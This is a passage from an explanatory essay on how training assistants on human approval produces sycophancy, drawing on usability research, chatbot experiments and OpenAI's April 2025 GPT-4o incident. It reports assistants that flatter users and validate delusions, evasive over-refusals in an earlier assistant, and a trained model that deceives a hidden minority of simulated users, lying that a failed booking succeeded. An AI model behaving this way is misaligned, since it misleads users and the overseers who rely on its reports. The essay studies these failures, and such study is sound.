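Small effects can still rearrange a ranking when many models have similar scores. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live site in July 2026, switching on the style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. But the adjusted rankings did not match tests of capability any better than the raw ones. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their data whether bold text and length sway voters or are part of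 what makes an answer good. They recommend publishing both rankings. Bold text mattered much less in conversations of several turns, but the length of the conversation may not be the reason, because people choose whether to continue.

The way people vote probably matters too. In *SocialArena* (2026), which tests social skills through role-play, raters followed detailed criteria and had to justify every preference. The longer answer won only 51% of the time. The answers were also short, so the criteria and justifications may not be the only reason.

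Developers can use leaderboard votes for training as well as ranking. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the votes on its own assistant and three more days to improve it. After adjustment for style, eight of the ten assistants narrowed their gap to NVIDIA's. The median answer from the assistant that gained most grew from 61 tokens (words or parts of words) to 508. Another gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length, so longer answers do not explain all the progress. Results on standard tests barely changed, and the changes had no clear relation to the gains with voters. One assistant became much more willing to help with harmful requests, although the agents also had other training data, which may have been responsible.

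### Experts, AI judges and personal profiles

By 2025 and 2026, developers were relying less on general contractors and more on specialists, AI judges and information about individual users. A doctor who rates answers can reject a pleasant one that recommends a dangerous dose, even if most patients would rate it highly. Expert raters bring their profession's idea of what a user needs, which may differ from what the user wants. It is less obvious who counts as an expert on a quarrel between friends, since a therapist might help the woman explore her feelings, while a mediator would want to hear from the friend.

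AI judges apply the ideas of whoever writes their instructions. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers kept human judgements of helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness according to written principles. They were dissatisfied with their previous assistant. *Constitutional AI* reports that it often refused to discuss controversial questions because human workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. Assistants trained with the AI judge were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. Human workers made that assessment, but the researchers had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so the researchers' idea of a good answer shaped both the training and the test.

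*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes two instructions for AI judges that show how much the wording can matter. Under the first, the model acts as an expert rater and decides whether a reply is harmful, for instance because it gives consequential advice "without modesty or care". Under the second, it decides which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote, with a reminder that people often vote for interesting and entertaining answers. The first judge represents a cautious professional, and the second an online audience. For the quarrel, the first might mark down a reply that confidently takes the woman's side, while the second might favour it if it was funny.

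AI judges can also match popular taste closely. Huang and colleagues compared human voters' ranking of their ten assistants with the assistants' rankings on various tests. The voters' ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking on WildBench, where an AI judge scores chat answers, but only 0.10 with the ranking on a competition mathematics test. These figures are rough because they cover only ten assistants. Some of the agreement between the AI judge and voters may also come from a shared preference for long answers rather than a shared sense of quality.

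Personalisation changes whose preferences count, since the assistant adapts to one person instead of the average rater. Some systems use the person's past conversations, and others use a short profile. In the review by Dönmez and Falenska, three times as many papers treated alignment mainly as optimising preferences, often drawn from many people, as treated it mainly as personalisation. Personalisation could restore the specified user that a general reward model lacks, but the assistant has to infer much of what it knows about that user. Dönmez and Falenska warn against inferring people's values too confidently or treating them as fixed.

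They suggest borrowing the psychologist Milton Rokeach's distinction between the ends people want and the means they prefer. If the woman has often liked reassuring replies, her history shows how she likes the assistant to talk to her, but it may show little about how much she wants to keep her friend. An assistant that confuses the two could become better at pleasing her without becoming more helpful.

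## Do people prefer the systems that serve them best?

People usually prefer the interface that helps them do a task better, but there are many exceptions. Usability researchers were studying these exceptions by the early 1990s, long before assistants were trained on ratings. Researchers have since found a harder case in experiments with chatbots, where people give higher ratings to advice that leaves them less willing to mend a quarrel.

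### Liking a system and doing well with it

In "Performance vs. Preference" (1993), Robert Bailey attacked the maxim that the customer is always right. He summarised several studies in which people's preferences did not match their performance, and argued that designers should treat the two separately. Anthony Andre and Christopher Wickens addressed the same problem in "When Users Want What's Not Best for Them" (1995).

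Raghavan and Perlman (2000), in *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ*, describe a typical case. They asked people to look up answers to questions in four ways: on a website with automatically generated links, on a website with keyword search, in paper documents with cross-references, and in paper documents with an index. They timed the participants, checked their answers, and had them rate each method at the end.

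| | Website with links | Website with search | Paper with cross-references | Paper with index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 83 | 107 | 121 | 105 |
| Correct answers | 77% | 78% | 76% | 77% |
| Rating for speed | 8.2 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Rating for usability | 7.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

People took almost the same time with the searchable website as with the indexed paper version, and their answers were equally accurate, but they thought the website was much faster and more usable. They also rated the cross-referenced paper version, which was the slowest method, slightly above the indexed one, though that difference in ratings is small enough to be chance.

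Before the experiment, the designer predicted how long each method would take. The speed ratings matched these predictions better than they matched the measured times. Raghavan and Perlman point out that someone who had collected only the final ratings could have concluded that the designer's intuition was perfect.

Participants also reported their confidence in each answer as they worked, and these reports reflected performance better than their final ratings did. People were more confident when they were right, and least confident with the slowest method. Their final ratings had lost most of this information and reflected a general impression, perhaps including how modern a website felt in 2000. Raghavan and Perlman suggest that such an impression may still be a better predictor than speed of whether people will buy or use a product. A company that mainly wants sales therefore has a reason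 to rely on the final ratings, even though they are less informative about performance.

People can also have good reasons to like a design that doesn't make them faster. Searching a website may be less tedious than turning pages, even if it takes as long, and measures of time and accuracy don't capture tedium. Bailey's argument for measuring preference and performance separately still holds, because a designer who knows only that people liked the website can't tell whether it saved them time.

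### How often preference and performance agree

In "Measuring Usability: Preference vs. Performance" (1994), Jakob Nielsen and Jonathan Levy collected 113 comparisons from 57 published studies. In 25% of the comparisons, users did not prefer the system they were more efficient with. Random choice would have produced disagreement about half the time, so preference was a useful but far from reliable guide to performance.

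In 2000 Erik Frøkjær, Morten Hertzum and Kasper Hornbæk analysed one experiment and a selection of papers from the CHI conference. They found no correlation between effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction, the three components of ISO's definition of usability, and recommended measuring all three. But they had detailed data from only one experiment, while Nielsen and Levy had depended on the statistics other researchers chose to publish.

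Hornbæk returned to the question with Effie Law in the 2007 paper *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*. They went through 2,090 papers from eight HCI journals and conferences and found 386 that reported suitable measurements. They requested the raw data for all 386 and ended up with 73 usable data sets.

| Measures compared | Average correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
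| Effectiveness and efficiency | .247 | 6.1% |
| Efficiency and satisfaction | .196 | 3.8% |
| Effectiveness and satisfaction | .164 | 2.7% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that satisfaction rose in exact proportion to effectiveness, and 0 would mean no such relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can predict. The correlation between effectiveness and satisfaction was 0.164, which squares to about 0.027, so how accurately people worked predicts about 2.7% of the variation in how satisfied they were.

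Harder tasks did not change the correlations. Hornbæk and Law also found that people's perceptions of something, such as their own speed, generally did not correlate with objective measures of the same thing. Their sample is limited to the fifth of the studies whose authors sent usable data, but they had no obvious reason to expect the participants in those studies to be unusual.

A shared variance of 2.7% seems to contradict Nielsen and Levy, who found agreement in 75% of cases. The two figures are compatible because they answer different questions. Hornbæk and Law's correlations describe individuals. If both measures follow a bell-shaped distribution with correlation r, and we pick two participants at random, the one who performed better is also the more satisfied with probability

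1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. For r = .164, this is 55%, slightly better than a coin toss.

Nielsen and Levy compared whole systems and recorded only whether performance and preference favoured the same one. A study averages each system's results over many people, which cancels out much of the variation between individuals. A participant who gives everything high marks or is tired that day also affects the results for both systems. By the same formula, 75% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about .71 between the systems' average performance and average preference.

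Suppose .71 is correct, and the choice of system accounts for 23% of the variation in people's accuracy and 23% of the variation in their satisfaction. Unrelated differences between individuals account for the rest. The correlation among individuals is then

0.71 × 0.23 = 0.16

which is almost exactly what Hornbæk and Law found. The 23% is an invented figure, chosen to make the sum work, but it shows that the same set of experiments could produce both results.

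Designers can therefore learn more from the average opinion of many users than from one person's rating, but averaging doesn't correct a preference that most users share. In about 28 of Nielsen and Levy's comparisons, or 25%, users preferred the less efficient system. Some of these results may have been flukes that a larger sample would have corrected. In the rest, more participants would only have made the designers surer that people liked the less efficient system. Chatbot ratings have the same limit.

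### How often chatbots take the user's side

Timing can't show whether advice about a friendship worked, so Cheng and colleagues began their study of social sycophancy by comparing AI models with human advisers. Their best-known result is that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a chatbot as "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the reader's point of view.

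The 49 is a difference in percentage points. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human responses affirmed what the person had done or planned to do in 39% of cases. The preprint by Cheng and colleagues gives a figure for each model, from 77% for the smaller Mistral model to 94% for DeepSeek. The average is 87%, which is 48 points above the human figure. A rate 48 per cent higher than the human one would be only 58%. The models affirmed people more than twice as often as humans did, so the usual reading of the 49 as a percentage increase understates the gap.

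The number 49 appears to be the average for three sets of prompts. The gap was 48 points for general advice and 51 for the Reddit disputes, where the human rate was zero because the researchers picked only posters who lost the vote. In the third set, models endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work.

These percentages leave out most replies to the first and third sets. The researchers excluded every reply that was neutral or only implied approval, because human annotators could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. If we count all replies to general requests for advice, GPT-4o explicitly affirmed the user about 19% of the time and humans about 12%. On this count, two of the eleven models affirmed people less often than humans did. Most of the models still took the user's side more than human advisers did, but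 the size of the difference depends heavily on how one treats replies that take no clear position.

### What people thought of the advice and what it did to them

The number of affirming replies doesn't show whether they harm anyone or whether people like them. Cheng and colleagues tested both questions in three experiments with 2,405 participants in all. Two used imagined dilemmas in which an online vote had gone against the person, and the third used live chats about real conflicts. This table shows how much higher or lower people scored after sycophantic advice in the first imagined-dilemma experiment and in the live chat.

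| | Imagined dilemma | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | -28% | -10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

In the imagined dilemmas, participants also wrote a message to the other person. After non-sycophantic advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. Nobody received these messages, but writing an apology is closer to apologising than ticking a box is.

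The advice may have had this effect partly because it rarely mentioned the point of view of the other person in the quarrel. In the live chats, fewer than one in ten of the sycophantic model's replies brought it up, while the non-sycophantic model did so far more often.

In the second imagined-dilemma experiment, the researchers told some people that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI, though an AI wrote all the replies. People trusted the reply less and rated it lower when they thought an AI had written it, but sycophancy affected their judgement about as much either way. So people's opinion of an adviser was a poor guide to how much it had influenced them.

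These results depend on what the researchers compared sycophancy with. In the live chats, they instructed the non-sycophantic model to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". One group therefore talked to a model that defended them and the other to a model that criticised them, and nobody talked to a neutral one. The 25% difference could mean that flattery made people surer of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Criticism was arguably deserved in the imagined dilemmas. For the live chats, however, the researchers sought ambiguous conflicts, so some of the people who became readier to apologise may have had little to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral condition and explain that people often took neutral replies as agreement.

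Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did compare sycophancy with neutrality, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They asked 1,099 people to discuss a conflict with one of two chatbots, one that agreed with them and one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. After a single conversation, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot did not blame the other person in the conflict more, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. This doesn't refute Cheng and colleagues, because blame and willingness to apologise are different measures. But it suggests that the disapproving model may have produced a good part of the effect they found.

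A third comparison is with a chatbot given no special instructions. Braden Hall and William Hart included one in an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, which Lee (2026) summarises in Korean in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of the 438 participants chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with its default settings.

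People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more detail. The default chatbot affected enjoyment and effort much as the validating one did. If this holds for other models and topics, the flattering chatbots in these experiments are close to what the public already uses. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from their live chats, both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the sycophantic version did.

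Lee reports that Hall and Hart take the longer messages as a sign that people were thinking harder. That is plausible, but people also write more when they have to defend themselves. Participants' sense of having learned something has the same weakness as the speed ratings for the website. It doesn't measure what they learned, and Hornbæk and Law found that such perceptions seldom match objective measures. Hall and Hart's results are good evidence that being challenged is less enjoyable, but weaker evidence that it did people good.

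In usability studies, Hornbæk and Law found that people who did better tended to be slightly more satisfied. In experiments on advice, Cheng and colleagues found that replies that agreed with users raised ratings and lowered users' willingness to make amends. But they chose to vary agreement because they suspected it would have these opposite effects, and they did not randomly sample everything people ask a chatbot. Someone who wants a recipe or help with a spreadsheet will probably prefer an answer that works, as most users did in Nielsen and Levy's comparisons. The evidence that people prefer replies that serve them worse is mainly about personal advice, where they can't easily check the result and one of the possible answers is unpleasant to hear.

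### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 1,364 Americans because one conversation can't show whether people get tired of flattery, or whether it changes how they treat their friends. For three weeks, participants either had no assigned chatbot or talked every other day to one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The conversations covered topics such as relationships, careers and personal habits.

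Throughout the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those who used the neutral one. They were also more likely to say they would act on the chatbot's advice. The sense of being understood grew over time, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. In a separate experiment, 391 people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but not for practical advice or new perspectives.

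Feeling understood by other people often goes with better relationships and a more open mind, but some of these hoped-for benefits did not appear. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt no more understood by others than the neutral group did, and became no more willing to accept that they might be wrong. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

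Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. The smaller gap statistically accounted for some of the drop in social satisfaction, but the researchers could not vary the gap on its own to test whether it caused the drop.

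The drop was only a fifth of a point, and people did not spend less time with others. The experiment lasted just three weeks, so it can't show whether the decline would fade as the novelty wears off or accumulate over years. It comes closer to measuring user welfare than a rating does, but it still relies on what people reported about themselves and did not track what happened to their relationships.

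Short experiments can also overstate a lasting harm. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, an article on the news site PsyPost, describes experiments in which people briefly discussed gun control and other political topics with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic one came away with a higher opinion of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for this effect after three weeks of personal advice and did not find it. The topics were different, so the two results don't directly conflict, but they are a reason not to assume that an effect seen in one sitting continues with regular use.

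### Whether people still want flattery when they notice it

People might prefer flattery only because they mistake it for an honest opinion. Cheng and colleagues asked participants in the live chats to write down their impressions of the model. About 7% of those who had talked to the sycophantic version described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had talked to the other version. Most people mentioned neither quality, but there was no sign that the flattered group found the model less objective.

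Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 participants try three unlabelled chatbots in turn, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose the one they would most like to keep talking to. Participants chose the sycophantic chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

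Most people therefore still chose the agreeable chatbot after trying the alternatives. But 45% chose one of the other two, a large minority for any company that gives everyone the same assistant. The chatbots had no labels, so the experiment couldn't establish whether people knew they were choosing agreement over judgement. Someone who chose the chatbot that "understood" her might have chosen differently if she had seen it agree just as warmly with her friend.

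Some people do run that kind of test. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. One person using ChatGPT to plan a start-up deliberately proposed bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. Others asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed, compared ChatGPT with rival assistants, or pretended to be somebody else.

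Many of those who noticed flattery disliked it. They complained about compliments that delayed the answer, and some wrote instructions to make the assistant more critical. One person with health anxiety blamed ChatGPT for supplying illness statistics on request without questioning whether they would help. But others dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation sought out affirming replies. Noshin and colleagues conclude that flattery can help users as well as harm them, and that developers should not try to remove it entirely.

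This is good evidence that some people value comfort from a chatbot even when they know it is inclined to agree with them. It is weaker evidence that the comfort helps, because it comes from people's accounts of their own experience. The XiaoIce user who talked for 29 hours might also have praised the chatbot, whether or not the conversation helped. The researchers also found these posts by searching for words related to flattery, which would miss people who never noticed it and may miss those who noticed and quietly stopped using ChatGPT. We therefore can't estimate from the forum how many users would turn the flattery off if they knew it was there.

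## How does training on approval make an assistant sycophantic?

Training on approval makes an assistant more sycophantic when flattering answers earn higher rewards than honest ones. Even a slight preference for flattery among raters is enough, because training can amplify it. OpenAI believes something like this happened in April 2025, after it added users' thumbs-up clicks to GPT-4o's training. But assistants also pick up sycophancy from other parts of their training, and a reward based on approval sometimes reduces it.

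### How a slight preference grows

Suppose the woman asks about her quarrel, and the starting model has two kinds of answer. It flatters her 10% of the time and suggests an apology 90% of the time. When raters compare the two, they pick the flattering answer in 60% of cases. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards is

ln(0.6/0.4) = ln(1.5) = 0.41

The ideal assistant multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward/β), where a lower β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β = 0.1, flattering answers gain on honest ones by a factor of exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. The odds of flattery were 10 to 90, or 0.111, and they become

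0.111 × 58 = 6.4

Odds of 6.4 to 1 equal a probability of about 86%, so the assistant now gives the honest answer only 14% of the time, even though raters chose it in 40% of their comparisons. This table shows the share of flattering answers after training for other values, when the share before training is 10%.

| How often raters choose flattery | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 5% | 0.2% |
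| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 55% | 12% | 14% | 45% |
| 60% | 14% | 20% | 86% |

If raters lean towards honesty by the same margin, flattery almost disappears. Optimisation strengthens whichever preference the raters have.

The calculation assumes that there are only two kinds of answer, that all answers of one kind earn the same reward, that the reward model has learned the raters' choices exactly, and that training reaches the ideal. The 86% therefore illustrates the mechanism and doesn't predict how any actual assistant will behave. It also depends on the starting model. If that model had flattered her only 1% of the time, the same training would raise the figure to 37%. If it had never flattered her, the figure would stay at zero, because 58 times zero is zero.

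### When the reward favours agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general version, in which answers of the same kind can earn different rewards. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief the user has revealed. Training increases it for a given prompt exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among answers that agree with the user than among answers that correct them.

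That average gives great weight to rare answers with very high rewards. Suppose every honest answer scores 0.5, while 99 in 100 flattering answers score 0 and the other scores 1.5. Honest answers score much higher on average, and with β = 1, flattery falls from 10% to about 6.5%. With β = 0.1, it rises to 96%, because the assistant now mostly gives the rare flattering answer that scores 1.5. A developer who checked only lightly trained versions would see sycophancy falling and could wrongly conclude that more training was safe.

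When training is light, only the average rewards matter. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, the average rewards depend on the average log-odds that raters choose agreement over correction, so strong preferences count for more than mild ones. For example, suppose 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer in each of five pairs, but only 5% do in a sixth. Agreement wins five of the six pairs, but the average log-odds is -0.15, so the correcting answers get a higher reward on average.

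Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's false belief. The second reason should matter most when people rate answers to their own questions, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did and as users do when they click a thumbs-up. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that letting people rate answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic assistants, but they did not test this.

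They did test whether existing reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30-40% of prompts, so they favoured the correction on most prompts.

The researchers next had a reward model pick the best of N answers, a simple form of optimisation that gets stronger as N grows. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This supports the mechanism, at least for questions with known answers.

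The theory also offers a remedy, subtracting a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the quarrel example, the smallest penalty that stops flattery from increasing is 0.41, the size of the reward gap. Developers would have to detect agreement reliably and know that the belief was false. That is feasible for a question about capital cities, but there is no reference answer for the woman's belief about her friend.

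### What predicted raters' choices

Raters compare answers that differ in many ways at once, so finding out whether they favour agreement takes careful analysis. The founding study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), came mostly from Anthropic. It began by showing that five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta behaved sycophantically in ordinary tasks. The assistants commented more favourably on an argument if the user claimed to like it. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and switched to India when the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when users challenged it this way.

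All five assistants had learned from human feedback, but that doesn't show that the feedback caused the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made for helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. It correctly predicted 71% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

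Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which reply workers chose, though not always the best. Workers also tended to favour truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can amplify even a small preference. A reply that wins 56% of the time has a reward gap of 0.24, which with β = 0.1 is enough to raise its share from 10% to 55%. In practice, the effect on flattery also depends on how strongly raters favour truthfulness and other qualities.

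Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people recognise when a flattering reply is wrong. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote replies that either agreed with the user or explained the error. To make the agreeing replies persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The reward model for Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgements, scored the sycophantic reply higher in 45% of the hardest cases. When the truthful reply corrected the user without explaining the error, the sycophantic reply scored higher 95% of the time.

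The workers in this test did not hold the misconceptions, which probably made them fairer judges than the users would have been. They also chose between the truth and unusually persuasive falsehoods, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary raters reward mistakes.

Optimising answers with the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers, the assistant became less likely to give in to a user's mistaken suggestion or repeat a wrong attribution of a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the assistant became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to tailor its feedback to their tastes. The two tests used different starting models as well as different methods. Sharma and colleagues also prompted a version of the reward model to value truthfulness. That version picked less sycophantic answers, so the original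 at least discouraged flattery less than it could have.

### Training on thumbs-up clicks from simulated users

A user who clicks thumbs-up on her own conversation has already told the assistant about herself, whereas the prompt usually contains nothing about a hired rater who compares two answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how an assistant can learn to exploit this information through training. They used simulated users, partly because giving harmful advice to real people would have raised ethical problems.

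The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small assistant that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Language models played the users and rated the assistant's replies. The researchers trained the assistant on these ratings, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

Within a few rounds, the assistant learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent, because they rewarded encouragement. In another set-up, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave low ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Lying about the booking goes beyond agreeing with the user, but both happen because the person giving the rating can't see whether the answer is true.

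Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy conversations exploitable. The assistant learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. This is possible because training can change the answers to one kind of prompt without changing the rest. If the rate of flattery rose from 10% to 86% for 2% of users and stayed at 10% for everyone else, the overall rate would rise only to 11.5%, which a developer could easily miss. In the experiment, standard tests of sycophancy often showed no change in the trained models.

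The remedies only partly worked. Adding safety examples did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. When another AI model removed harmful conversations, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned instead to talk users out of their trips, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York.

The experiment shows that a good average rating can hide serious harm to a few people, and that an assistant that agrees with users can go on to deceive them if deception earns better ratings. It can't show how many real people reward harmful advice, because the researchers chose how the simulated users would react.

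### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI used real thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to train an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company described the update a week after launch in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's reinforcement learning combined several rewards, based on whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users liked it.

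The April update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI had reason to include it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user feedback probably strengthened the shift towards agreement.

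Adding a reward can weaken an existing one by reducing its share of the total. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than an honest one, and the thumbs-up reward scores it 0.41 higher. If the primary reward has nine times the weight, flattery loses 0.23 overall, and with β = 0.1, flattering answers fall from 10% to about 1% of responses. If the two rewards have equal weight, flattery gains 0.05, and flattering answers rise to 16%. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and these numbers are invented, but they show how an update can make training favour flattery even while the primary reward still penalises it.

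OpenAI's usual tests before launch looked good, and people in a small A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch. OpenAI weighed the update's good scores against a few people's impressions and chose to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, which a user reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*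 (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

In November 2025, the New York Times published a more critical account of these events by Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By their account, as summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because people who tried it came back more often. The team responsible for the model's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it.

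The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some had worried more about tone and style. The newspaper's sources recalled a warning about sycophancy itself. OpenAI had an interest in making the failure look hard to foresee, while former employees may have remembered their doubts as clearer than they were. In both accounts, some staff had misgivings and the company gave more weight to favourable results from users.

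In describing the A/B test, OpenAI stressed that people liked the model, while The Decoder stressed that they returned to it. Both could be true, because OpenAI's tests normally included ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Either way, user approval affected the update twice, as a reward in training and as evidence for launching it. The A/B test therefore couldn't independently check the new reward, because flattery could raise both the reward and the test results.

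This is the best-documented case of user feedback apparently making a commercial assistant more sycophantic, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It has not published a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without that feedback.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Language models can also be sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences. In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from users who introduced themselves as holding a particular view, for instance on politics or philosophy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that large models already agreed with the user's opinion before RLHF, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency.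 A later test of OpenAI's base models, which have only learned to predict text, found little or no such sycophancy. Other researchers have since disagreed about whether base models are sycophantic.

Yao and colleagues argue that these studies were measuring different things. A model changes its answer when a user's claim has more influence than the model's own confidence. They therefore measured the model's lead for its answer:

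lead = log(probability of its own answer) - log(probability of the suggested answer)

Suppose a user's claim reduces the lead of a model's original answer by 2. A base model with a lead of 1 changes its answer, while an assistant with a lead of 5 keeps its own, although the claim influenced both equally. Later training usually makes models more confident, so counting changed answers can make an assistant look less sycophantic than the base model even if it gives the user's opinion just as much weight.

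The team tested 13 versions of small open models at different stages of training. Every base model already moved towards a claim in the prompt, and it moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. Later training mostly preserved this ranking of sources. They compared base models with their finished versions on ten pairs of claims across four sets of questions, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases.

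Giving way in conversation had a different origin. When a user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The finished assistants dropped more than half of the answers they were least confident in, and between 6% and 52% of those they were most confident in. If the user instead replied "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option, the assistants switched to it in 61-100% of cases.

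This habit of giving way appeared before the models had learned from any comparisons. In the open model Tülu 3, it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and weakened in the next stage, which used comparisons. In OLMo 2, another open model, it grew at both stages. Training on preferences can therefore strengthen or weaken a tendency that imitation has already introduced. Sharma and colleagues likewise found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

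These findings weaken the case that ratings cause all sycophancy, but they don't rule ratings out as a cause. People also choose the example answers, and may prefer agreeable ones. Yao and colleagues worked mainly with models of seven or eight billion parameters, and read each answer from a single letter. Larger assistants that reason before answering may behave differently, and a multiple-choice test can't detect excessive validation in a reply about a quarrel.

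### Warmth training

Developers may also cause sycophancy by making an assistant warmer, even if they don't train it on ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies, then asked the models factual and medical questions.

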